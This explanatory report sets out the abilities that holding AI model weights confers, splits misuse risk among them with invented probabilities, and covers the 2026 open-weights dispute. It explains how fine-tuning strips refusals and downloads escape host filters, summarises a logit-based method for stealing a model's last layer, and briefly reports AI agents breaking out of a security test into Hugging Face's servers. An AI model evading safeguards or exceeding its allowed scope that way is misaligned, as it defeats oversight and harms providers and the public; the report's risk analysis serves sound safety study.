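# What Access to Model Weights Allows, and How Much Misuse Risk Each Part Adds

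## What model weights are and what holding them allows

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a reply. How it does this depends mostly on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of weights. The code that does the arithmetic is short by comparison and often public, so a person with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware effectively has the model.

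Developers differ in what they do with this file. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its Claude models. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published those of its R1 model. OpenAI keeps most of its models private but published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight, but it is not necessarily open source. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare, most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

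Anyone who downloads a model's weights can look inside the model, change it, run it with nobody watching, run it as much as their hardware allows, and keep it permanently. The usual choice between "open" and "closed" leaves out how much danger each of these abilities adds and whether a developer could grant one without the others.

### Running a model and changing it

To run a model (the technical word is inference) is to compute

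output = f(input, weights)

where f stands for the fixed sequence of arithmetic that the code lays down. A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes, layer by layer, large sets of intermediate numbers, the activations, and ends with a raw score, a logit, for every token that could come next. The program picks one token on the basis of these scores, adds it to the text and starts again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes. The weights are the same after the last pass as they were before the first.

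Training does change them. For each example the program measures the error in the model's output and works out the gradient, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose. Then it moves each weight a little the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost for the leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new and usually far less data. It either changes the existing weights or leaves them alone and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore pays only for the fine-tuning, not for the original training.

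### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A hosted model is one that users can reach only through someone else's service or programming interface (API). Each question goes to the machines of the host, whoever runs the model. The host knows which account sent the question and can check the text against a filter before the model processes it. The host can also check the reply, store a record of the question and reply, and decide whether to send the reply. It can cap the number of questions per hour, close the account, or replace the model overnight with a different version. The user gets text, plus whatever else the host decides to include.

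A user who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on a machine they control. The developer then receives none of the questions or replies, and no filter runs unless the user installs one.

Many people who use open-weight models run them on hardware they don't own. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where such a model may run: the user's own hardware, rented general-purpose cloud machines, and platforms that specialise in serving models, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. The developer doesn't see the traffic by default in any of them. However, a specialised platform knows which models its customers use, and the developer might persuade it to monitor their use. The platform can apply controls as any other host can, but they bind only the people who choose to use it, since anyone can still download the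 weights and run them elsewhere.

The safeguards a user meets depend on whether they download the model or use it through a host. Built-in safeguards are safe behaviours that the developer has trained into the weights, mainly refusing harmful requests. External safeguards are measures the host adds around the model, such as input and output filters, logging, identity checks and bans. A downloaded model keeps its built-in safeguards until someone changes the weights, but the host's external safeguards no longer apply. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can switch the filter off with no effort.

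Neither kind of safeguard is reliable on its own. Attackers still find prompts that get harmful replies out of hosted models (jailbreaks), despite the training and the filters, so developers combine several imperfect safeguards. Someone with a downloaded copy faces only the built-in safeguard and can try to weaken it by changing the weights.

### Five affordances

An affordance is something that a given kind of access lets a person do with a model. Full possession of the weights brings five.

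Inspecting internals means reading a model's weights and any value computed from them for any input, including activations, gradients and all the logits. It does not change the model. Safety researchers need this access to study how a model produces its outputs. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the state of the art.

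Modifying parameters means changing the weights or adding new ones. Fine-tuning is the main method. Others are quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and pruning, which removes parts of the model. A cleverly worded prompt does not modify parameters because it changes only the input. One ordinary reason to modify a model, mentioned by Bengio and colleagues, is to adapt it to minority languages that the original developer served badly.

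Running a model unobserved means that nobody except the user can see, record, filter or refuse its inputs and outputs. The degree of privacy depends on where the model runs. A model on a laptop at home is hidden from everyone else. A model on a rented cloud machine is hidden from the developer, but the cloud company at least knows who pays the bill. Hospitals and banks have an obvious reason to want this privacy, because confidentiality rules may forbid them to send patient or customer records to a third party.

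Running without volume limits means that no host's quota, price list or rate limit restricts how much output a user can generate, though hardware, electricity and time still do. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Brammer (2023) judged that average consumer machines could not run the large, powerful models of that year. She also noted that developers were releasing small but capable models, and that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, would lower the barrier further. Unlimited volume also has innocent uses, such as transcribing and indexing a library's whole archive.

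Permanent possession means that once a person has a copy of the model, nobody else can withdraw, alter or retire it, and the person can make more copies and pass them on. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot replace the copies people have downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper appeared. Permanent possession also helps science. Kapoor and colleagues complain that developers regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them.

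Inspection means reading the quantities in the formula above, and modification means replacing the weights with new ones. A host can do both on a user's behalf and return the result without releasing the weights, and some hosts do, through fine-tuning services and research interfaces. The other three affordances come from the absence of a host's control: nobody can monitor users, limit their use, or cut them off. A host could promise not to keep logs or could set no cap, but the user would then depend on the host not changing its mind. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI systems, lists the inability to monitor downloaded weights and the reduced power to intervene or revoke access among the motives for keeping parts of a system closed.

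Modifying the weights can undermine a model's built-in safeguards, and running the model without a host removes the external ones. This is one reason some of the risk may appear only when a person has several of these abilities at once.

### How earlier lists divide the same ground

Kapoor and colleagues also list five properties that set open models apart, though not the same five. Casper and colleagues say open-weight models are difficult to manage because people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly. Brammer divides access into seven levels. Level 0 is a fully closed model, and Level 1 is the publication of a technical paper. At Level 2 outsiders can send queries through an API, and at Level 3 a "modular" or research API gives them more insight into the model. At Level 4 they can download the model after applying or registering, and at Level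 5 they can download it without doing either. Level 6 is the release of everything.

| | Kapoor and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Brammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect internals | Folded into "greater customizability" | Absent from the difficulties; open research counts as a benefit | Partly, from Level 3 |
| Modify parameters | Greater customizability | Arbitrary modification | From Level 4 |
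| Run unobserved | Two properties: local inference, and inability to monitor or moderate | Use without oversight | From Level 4 |
| Run without volume limits | Absent | Absent | Implied: a host can set rate limits at Level 2 |
| Keep permanently | Inability to rescind access | Irreversible spread | Host can revoke at Levels 2 and 3; no way back at Level 6 |
| Who gets access | Broader access | Part of irreversible spread | Difference between Levels 4 and 5 |

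Kapoor and colleagues treat activations and gradients as material for adapting a model, which is reasonable up to a point, since fine-tuning requires gradients. But a person can read a model's internals without changing them, and a host can allow the reading and forbid the change, so the two need separate names. Kapoor and colleagues also list local use and the developer's inability to monitor use as two properties, though they are nearly the same fact. When a hospital runs a model on its own machines, its data stays private and the developer cannot see how the model is used. The two properties differ only when the model runs on a third party's machines, where use is no longer local but the developer still cannot see it.

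In the body of their paper, Casper and colleagues give a longer list of difficulties, and most of the extra items are consequences. Users can disable external safeguards because there is no host. Open models also pass through long supply chains, and researchers struggle to track where they end up, but these are problems for other people rather than abilities the holder gains. The list omits inspection because it covers only difficulties. Inspection may still add some risk, since Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

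Brammer is the only one of the three to mention rate limits, and she treats them mainly as a defence against automated scraping and floods of requests that overwhelm a server. None of the three lists covers whether a cap on volume also holds back other misuse. Her levels also leave out hosted fine-tuning, since the host prevents fine-tuning at Level 3 and the user has a downloaded copy at Level 4. OpenAI was selling hosted fine-tuning for one of its models within weeks of her report, and the later table in the *International AI Safety Report* gives it its own row.

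A deeper limitation of a ladder is that each level combines several changes. Brammer rates the risk of malicious use as low at Levels 0 and 1, low-medium at Level 2, medium at Level 3, medium-high at Levels 4 and 5, and high at Level 6. She says the ratings rest partly on the collective judgement of a working group. Even if every rating is right, readers can't tell from them whether the jump at Level 4 comes from modification, the lack of monitoring, or the combination of the two. The last step is even harder to interpret, because her definition of a downloadable model allows the developer to withhold some components, possibly including the weights.

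### Who gets access

"Broader access", the first property on Kapoor and colleagues' list, differs in kind from the other four. It concerns how many people, and which people, can get the weights, whereas affordances concern what a person can do after getting them. One vetted laboratory with a private copy of a model has all five affordances, and a hundred million chatbot users may have none.

The total risk depends heavily on how many people have the weights, but developers have trouble controlling that number once any copy has left their machines. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers, case by case. Brammer recounts that they leaked online one week after the company began to take requests. Screening controlled only who received the first copies. She therefore rates the risk of malicious use as medium-high for downloads both with and without screening.

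Practical barriers further limit who can use the weights. *Beyond Release* distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can access. A weights file on a public website is available to everyone, but someone who lacks the hardware to load it or the skill to set it up gets little from it directly.

### Misuse risk and marginal risk

Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from people using a model with harmful intent, for example to defraud someone or break into a computer system. It excludes accidents and malfunctions.

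Marginal risk is the risk that a kind of access adds, compared with what the same people could do without it. Its size depends on the baseline, which Kapoor and colleagues say can be existing technology such as web search, a closed model behind an API, or a hypothetical alternative. An open-weight model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if a web search would find the same facts. When the baseline is a closed model, Kapoor and colleagues insist that the analyst check how well its safeguards work in practice.

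They applied the method to two kinds of misuse. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk of open models considerable, because users can tune an image model to a particular person, easily circumvent any guardrails, and run the result on an ordinary laptop. For the automated search for software vulnerabilities, they judged it low. That second judgment was made in February 2024 and is now dated. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents that find previously unknown flaws in software. They also point out that if each new release is compared with the models already in circulation, every increase in risk can look small enough to accept while the total keeps climbing.

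## How to work out what each affordance adds to the risk

Comparing downloadable weights with a hosted model gives a single figure for the marginal risk of all five affordances together. To split that figure, an analyst has to look at cases where a person has only some of the affordances. The analyst can start with a hosted model and add affordances, or start with downloadable weights and remove them.

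The analyst can start with ordinary hosted access, add one affordance, and estimate how much the risk rises. For instance, a host might let customers fine-tune its model while still monitoring what they do with it. The analyst can also start with full possession of the weights, take one affordance away, and estimate how much the risk falls. This would be the case if a developer found a way to publish weights that nobody could modify.

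The two comparisons give the same result when an affordance adds the same amount of risk whatever else the person has. When affordances depend on each other, as modification and unobserved use do, the results can differ tenfold.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone wants to use a model for a harmful project, which succeeds if the model complies with the requests and nobody stops the person. The probability of compliance is 0.2 for an unmodified model and 0.95 for a modified one, since fine-tuning can remove trained refusals. The probability that nobody stops the person is 0.1 when a host monitors them and 1.0 when they run the model unobserved. If compliance and not being stopped are independent, the probability of success is the product of the two.

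| What the person has | Model complies | Nobody stops them | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Hosted access plus modification | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Unobserved use, no modification | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Adding both modification and unobserved use to hosted access raises the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.95, an increase of 0.93. Modification alone adds 0.095 − 0.02 = 0.075, and unobserved use alone adds 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18. Together these make 0.255, a little over a quarter of the increase. The other 0.675 is the interaction, which appears only when the person has both affordances.

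Removing one affordance at a time from full access gives much larger numbers. Without modification, the chance of success falls from 0.95 to 0.2, so modification accounts for 0.75. Without unobserved use, it falls to 0.095, so unobserved use accounts for 0.855. The two contributions add up to 1.605, far more than the whole increase, because each includes all of the interaction.

The interaction is large because each safeguard covers for the loss of the other. A modified model on a monitored service nearly always does what the person asks, but the host still stops nine projects in ten. An unmodified model on a private machine has nobody watching it, yet it refuses four times in five. In symbols, if modification raises compliance from c₀ to c₁ and unobserved use raises the chance of not being stopped from s₀ to s₁, then

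increase = (c₁ − c₀) × s₀ + c₀ × (s₁ − s₀) + (c₁ − c₀) × (s₁ − s₀)

The last term is the interaction, here 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

### Dividing the total

Neither pair of figures adds up to 0.93, so neither can serve as a division of the total, but the Shapley value can. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share out the winnings of a game among players who achieve more together than apart. Here, an affordance's Shapley value is the average rise in risk when that affordance is added, taken over every possible order of adding the affordances one at a time.

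Two affordances can be added in only two orders. Modification adds 0.075 if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes second, an average of about 0.41. Unobserved use adds 0.18 if it comes first and 0.855 if it comes second, an average of about 0.52. The shares now add up to 0.93. With only two affordances, the method gives each its solo contribution plus half of the interaction.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. An affordance that never changes the risk must get nothing, and two affordances that can always be swapped without changing the risk must get equal shares. The shares for two harms combined must equal the sum of the shares for each harm. This last condition lets an analyst assess fraud and hacking separately, weight the results by severity and add them up.

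The conditions are reasonable for accounting, but the averaged shares are a poor guide to most decisions. People don't acquire affordances in a random order, and someone who downloads a model gets them all at once. The decision also usually determines which comparison matters. For a host considering whether to sell fine-tuning with its monitoring still in place, the relevant figure is 0.075. For a developer who will publish the weights anyway and wants to know how much making them impossible to modify would reduce the risk, it is 0.75. Using 0.41 for both would overstate the risk of hosted fine-tuning more than fivefold and understate the benefit of tamper resistance by almost half.

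The method also needs a lot of data. Five affordances give 32 combinations and 120 orders in which to add them, and few of those combinations exist as products that anyone could test.

### Why no affordance has a fixed share

Now suppose the host is careless, so that the chance of not being stopped is 0.9 even on the hosted service, while the model and the person stay the same. Hosted access alone gives a success rate of 0.18, and adding modification raises it to 0.855. The two unobserved cases stay at 0.2 and 0.95, so the total increase, from 0.18 to 0.95, is 0.77.

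| Method | Modification, strict host | Unobserved use, strict host | Modification, weak host | Unobserved use, weak host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to hosted access | 0.075 | 0.18 | 0.675 | 0.02 |
| Remove from full access | 0.75 | 0.855 | 0.75 | 0.095 |
| Average over orders | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

With the weak host, unobserved use drops from the larger share of the risk to almost none, because there is little to gain from escaping a host that rarely intervenes. Modification then accounts for nearly all of the risk. Claims that "the real danger is fine-tuning" or "the real danger is the lack of monitoring" therefore depend on how well hosts monitor, even if the people making them don't say so. The table also shows that hosted fine-tuning looks nearly harmless under the strict host, at 0.075, but has most of the risk of a full release under the weak one.

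The shares depend on the person as much as on the host. Someone skilled at writing jailbreaks might get the unmodified model to comply with probability 0.8. Under the strict host, the averaged share of modification then falls to 0.08, while that of unobserved use rises to 0.79. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) complains that developers often don't state what they assume about the person when they assess misuse. He proposes that they specify six attributes of the person or group before testing a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and how long they can keep trying. A lack of money or infrastructure can cut both shares to zero, because someone who cannot afford the hardware to run a large model gains nothing from being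 allowed to run it privately.

The shares also depend on the kind of harm. Software maintainers routinely search their programs for security flaws, so a model will often help with this and a host will often see nothing wrong. If the chance of compliance and the chance of not being stopped both start at 0.9, misuse through hosted access already succeeds with probability 0.81. Full access adds only 0.14, of which 0.05 comes from modification and 0.09 from unobserved use. Some harms also need steps that no model can perform, such as laboratory work. If only one project in ten gets through those steps, every success probability in the example, and every increase, falls to a tenth of its value.

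The assumption of independence is also questionable. A person whom nobody is watching can ask again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 chance of success, ten attempts on an unmodified model would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If the strict host closes the account after one attempt, the averaged shares become about 0.09 for modification and 0.89 for unobserved use. The interaction nearly vanishes because repeated attempts now overcome refusals, as modification did before. Refusals of the same request are probably not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it shows that two affordances can substitute for each other as well as reinforce each other.

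Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position without the arithmetic in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They estimate risk along four dimensions: the deployment environment, the threat source, the capability the model supplies, and society's resilience. They hold that a change in the deployment environment can alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same, and that a dangerous capability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. They therefore think developers of open-weight models should set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions more conservatively. They expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning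 such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

### The marginal-risk framework, one affordance at a time

Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk with a six-step method. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system and how.

1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and the people likely to try, with their resources.
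2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Before open image models spread, for example, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, both technical, such as spam filters, and legal.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, that is, of how far open models go beyond the existing risk and get past the existing defences.
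5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, including with defences that use AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that this does not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own as evidence that open models increase the risk.

An analyst can apply the framework to a single affordance. The threat in the first step stays the same whichever affordance is under study, but the comparison in the fourth step changes. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines there, so the analyst can compare hosted access with and without fine-tuning, or compare downloadable weights with weights that nobody can modify. The framework has no rule for choosing between these two comparisons, and each pass through the six steps measures one difference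 from one baseline. To separate two affordances, the analyst has to assess all four arrangements in the worked example and record in the sixth step which other affordances the person was assumed to have.

The fifth step is the most useful for separating affordances, because defences often work against one but not the others. Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop the models from spreading or people from using them in private. But they think that authorities and platforms can and should crack down on the distribution of versions tuned to make sexual images of real people. That defence limits how many people benefit from one person's modification, but it doesn't prevent unobserved use.

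Evidence for the fourth step is scarce, and Kapoor and colleagues explain why for software flaws. A host can monitor the use of a closed model, but they doubt that it could reliably distinguish an attacker looking for flaws from a programmer doing the same. In other words, they doubt that the strict host in the worked example exists for this harm. Zhang cites a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that marginal-risk results can mislead, because comparing them requires a shared baseline that is often hard to establish. The framework also has acknowledged limits. It cannot weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of.

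### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 a new Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the leading American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the argument that followed to Kimi K3's release. Reports circulated that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July the chip maker NVIDIA and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that declined to sign.

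Much of the letter concerns competition and cost. Its safety claims are, in effect, claims about how much risk each affordance adds. The signatories accept that weights pass beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace, so they assign some risk to permanent possession and modification. They also maintain that inspection and modification reduce risk, because many researchers can find flaws in a model and build safeguards for it. Finally, they dispute the baseline, arguing that a hosted model is not automatically safe because outsiders may not notice when it fails and intruders can breach it. This last point is an argument for using the weak-host columns of the table, where release adds less risk and the loss of monitoring adds very little.

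The signatories' other main argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In an incident that month, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face first turned to a commercial hosted model for help with its response, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, points out that the intruder was a closed model. The intrusion is weak evidence about misuse because no person with harmful intent was directing the agents. The response is better evidence that a host's filters can stop a defender as well as an attacker, although a single case can't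 show how often this happens.

On the invented numbers, defenders who hold the weights would have to foil roughly 98 per cent of the projects that would otherwise succeed to bring the success rate down from 0.95 to the strict host's 0.02. Matching the weak host's 0.18 would take about 81 per cent, which is still a lot to ask. Both figures assume that hosted access gives defenders no such help. But if attackers already have another open-weight model that is just as capable, the baseline is itself 0.95, so the new release does not raise their chances and any help to defenders is a net gain. This is the best case for the letter, and it fits the occasion well because Kimi K3 was already public and an American ban could not have recalled it. It fits less well when a developer is about to publish a model more capable than any that attackers can already get.

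Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wrote that open weights potentially carry a higher risk when a model is capable enough to help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, because it is very hard to apply guardrails or monitor use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights. In this report's terms, he names modification, unobserved use and permanent possession, but he does not divide the risk among them.

 

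Amodei's strongest point is about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. If so, defenders would foil very few projects in time, and the letter's argument from cybersecurity would not apply to biology, since software makers can often fix a flaw within days. Both sides could be right, each about a different harm. Amodei also argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not reach bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would narrow the group of people with access but leave every affordance available to those most likely to misuse them.

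He would rather governments required safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and used the results to settle whether open weights add risk. This is sensible, but the usual test of a model measures only part of that risk. Testing the model as shipped estimates the 0.2 in the example. Estimating the 0.95 means testing it again after a determined attempt to modify it, and estimating the 0.1 requires a separate test of the host's monitoring. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If such a judgement proves wrong, a host can still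 tighten its controls, but a developer who has published the weights cannot.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model themselves. Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models. They signed the letter but, as Shivam reports, did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA formed three days later to build and share open security tools. Their absence matters because the argument from defence depends on companies doing the defensive work.

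In October, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper for businesses that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper's central claim is that "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The risk depends on the model, what people use it for and the safeguards around it. The paper sorts possible harms into five categories and 30 narrower types, and recommends that businesses add their own input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight.

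The strongest version of the claim is that releasing weights changes who has to supply the safeguards, and that the risk then depends on whether that party does so. This holds for a bank that runs an open-weight model behind its customer-service chatbot. Because the bank is the host, its customers have no more affordances than they would with a closed model, and a careful bank may stop more misuse than a careless API provider. The worked example supports this, since hosted access carries nine times as much risk under the weak host as under the strict one, with the weights closed in both cases.

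The claim does not extend to a person who downloads the weights in order to do harm. That person would be responsible for installing the filters and has every reason not to. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge this difficulty when they write that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once an organisation holds the weights. Their paper is therefore compatible with Amodei's post. The paper is mostly about the risk from one deployment, where a responsible company stands between the model and its users. Amodei is concerned with the total risk from everyone who has a copy, and well-run deployments do not lower the chance that someone outside them succeeds in doing harm.

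Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies' list of risks has since been added to a public index that scores open-weight and closed models on how they handle both harmful and legitimate requests. These scores make it easier to compare how readily different models comply. Estimating how much of the risk comes from modification and how much from unobserved use would also require scores for the same models after tampering, and data on how often each host catches people who misuse them.

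## Inspecting a model's internals

A person inspecting a model can read its parameters, which are the same for every input, and the activations, logits and gradients computed for each input. A host can share the computed values a few at a time, but letting someone read all the parameters gives them the model.

A computer reads a file by copying it, so anyone who has read every weight also has the other four affordances. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. This is how Meta's release of LLaMA to selected researchers could end in a leak. Someone who steals the weights gets the same affordances. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to carry risks similar to those of a deliberate release, possibly with none of the precautions, though they knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

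Computed values are easier to control because the host still runs the model and can decide for each request which activations to return, how precisely, and to whom. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside testers' access into levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access adds the rest, including gradients and the freedom to fine-tune, so the term covers both inspection and modification. They note that a developer can offer some of these tools through an API without releasing the parameters. A person can therefore have this kind of inspection without any of the other four affordances.

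### Why inspection alone should add little risk

To do harm with a model, a person needs something it produces, such as a fraudulent email, a fake image or malicious code. Activations and gradients provide only information about the model, which is useful only to someone who can act on it by writing better prompts, changing the weights or rebuilding the model elsewhere. If this argument is right, most of the risk comes from whatever lets someone do those things.

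Harm requires outputs, but some internals reveal much of the same information. If a host blocked a reply but still returned its logits, the user could work out roughly what the reply would have been. The last activations before the logits reveal nearly as much. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the complete list of next-token probabilities determines those activations up to a linear transformation that is the same for every input. The activations also determine the probabilities, since the model computes the probabilities from them using its last layer of weights. A host that filters text therefore also has to withhold the logits and last activations for the text it blocks, or the filter does little.

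Activations can also hold facts that never reach the reply. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that recovered facts from a model's intermediate layers after the experimenters had told the model not to reveal them. Someone could do harm just by reading activations, for instance if a company's assistant has confidential documents in its input. But this harm is narrow, because it arises only when somebody else supplied part of the input, and because it yields individual facts, whereas fraud or hacking usually takes long stretches of working text or code.

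### Recovering part of a model from its outputs

In 2024, researchers recovered weights from commercial models using values that ordinary customers could obtain. This made it harder to defend the idea that inspecting a model yields information about it but never any of its weights.

The method works because a language model has far fewer activations in its last layer than tokens in its vocabulary. The model multiplies those activations, perhaps 2,000 numbers, by a grid of weights to get a logit for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens, so it can't produce every possible list of logits. For example, a tiny model might have two activations, a and b, and three tokens whose logits are a, b and a + b. The third logit always equals the sum of the other two. Anyone who collects enough lists of logits will notice this, conclude that only two numbers lie behind each list, and learn how the last layer combines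 them. They can't tell whether those two numbers are a and b or mixtures of them, such as a + b and a − b, so they learn the weights only up to that kind of mixing. On a real model, the same calculation gives the number of activations in the last layer and then the layer's weights, with the same ambiguity.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to five OpenAI models with the company's permission. No provider they knew of returned full lists of logits, but two settings in OpenAI's API together revealed them. One returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose.

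| OpenAI model | Number of last-layer activations | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

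The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, it connects 4,096 activations to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it has about 131 million weights, less than 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to learn the layer before it, because the earlier steps are not simple multiplications. They also thought that learning the last layer had no immediate practical consequences.

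That limit applies to a person who sees only the final scores. Carlini and colleagues mention that Milli and others reconstructed a two-layer network almost exactly from gradients in 2019, though such methods do not scale to language models. A host that returned every layer's activations in bulk would show the user each layer's inputs and outputs, which ought to make reconstruction easier. Charnock and colleagues list reverse engineering and theft of weights among the risks of deeper access without safeguards. A host can let people inspect computed values without letting them obtain the weights, but only if it limits how much each person sees.

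The researchers told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. After 90 days Google changed its interface, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. According to the accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies restricted requests that used log-probabilities and logit bias together. The attack was still possible, but it became more expensive. By the paper's estimate, using both settings together makes the attack about ten times cheaper, so separating them would raise the cost of extracting babbage's last layer from $12 to about $120. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable. Removing logit bias everywhere would have been the simplest fix, but programmers use it for legitimate purposes such as forcing a reply into a fixed format.

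Accounts differ on what providers have done since then. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (October 2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote that OpenAI's interfaces still let a user find the log-probability of any token. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Ellis, Wang and colleagues write that most commercial providers now reveal the log-probability of only the chosen token and no longer offer logit bias. Microsoft's documentation lists log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. But in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported getting five log-probabilities per token from GPT-5.1 and an error when asking GPT-5.2 for more than one. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but the settings evidently vary from model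 to model.

Even the narrower interfaces reveal some information about a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues show that twenty log-probabilities from a single request reveal how many bits a provider's model uses for each logit. They found that OpenAI had moved from 32 bits in GPT-4 to 16 in GPT-4o. Ellis and colleagues assumed a more restricted interface that returns one log-probability per token. They sampled unusual prompts until the same tokens had appeared in response to many of them, then looked for the same hidden pattern in the scores. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights.

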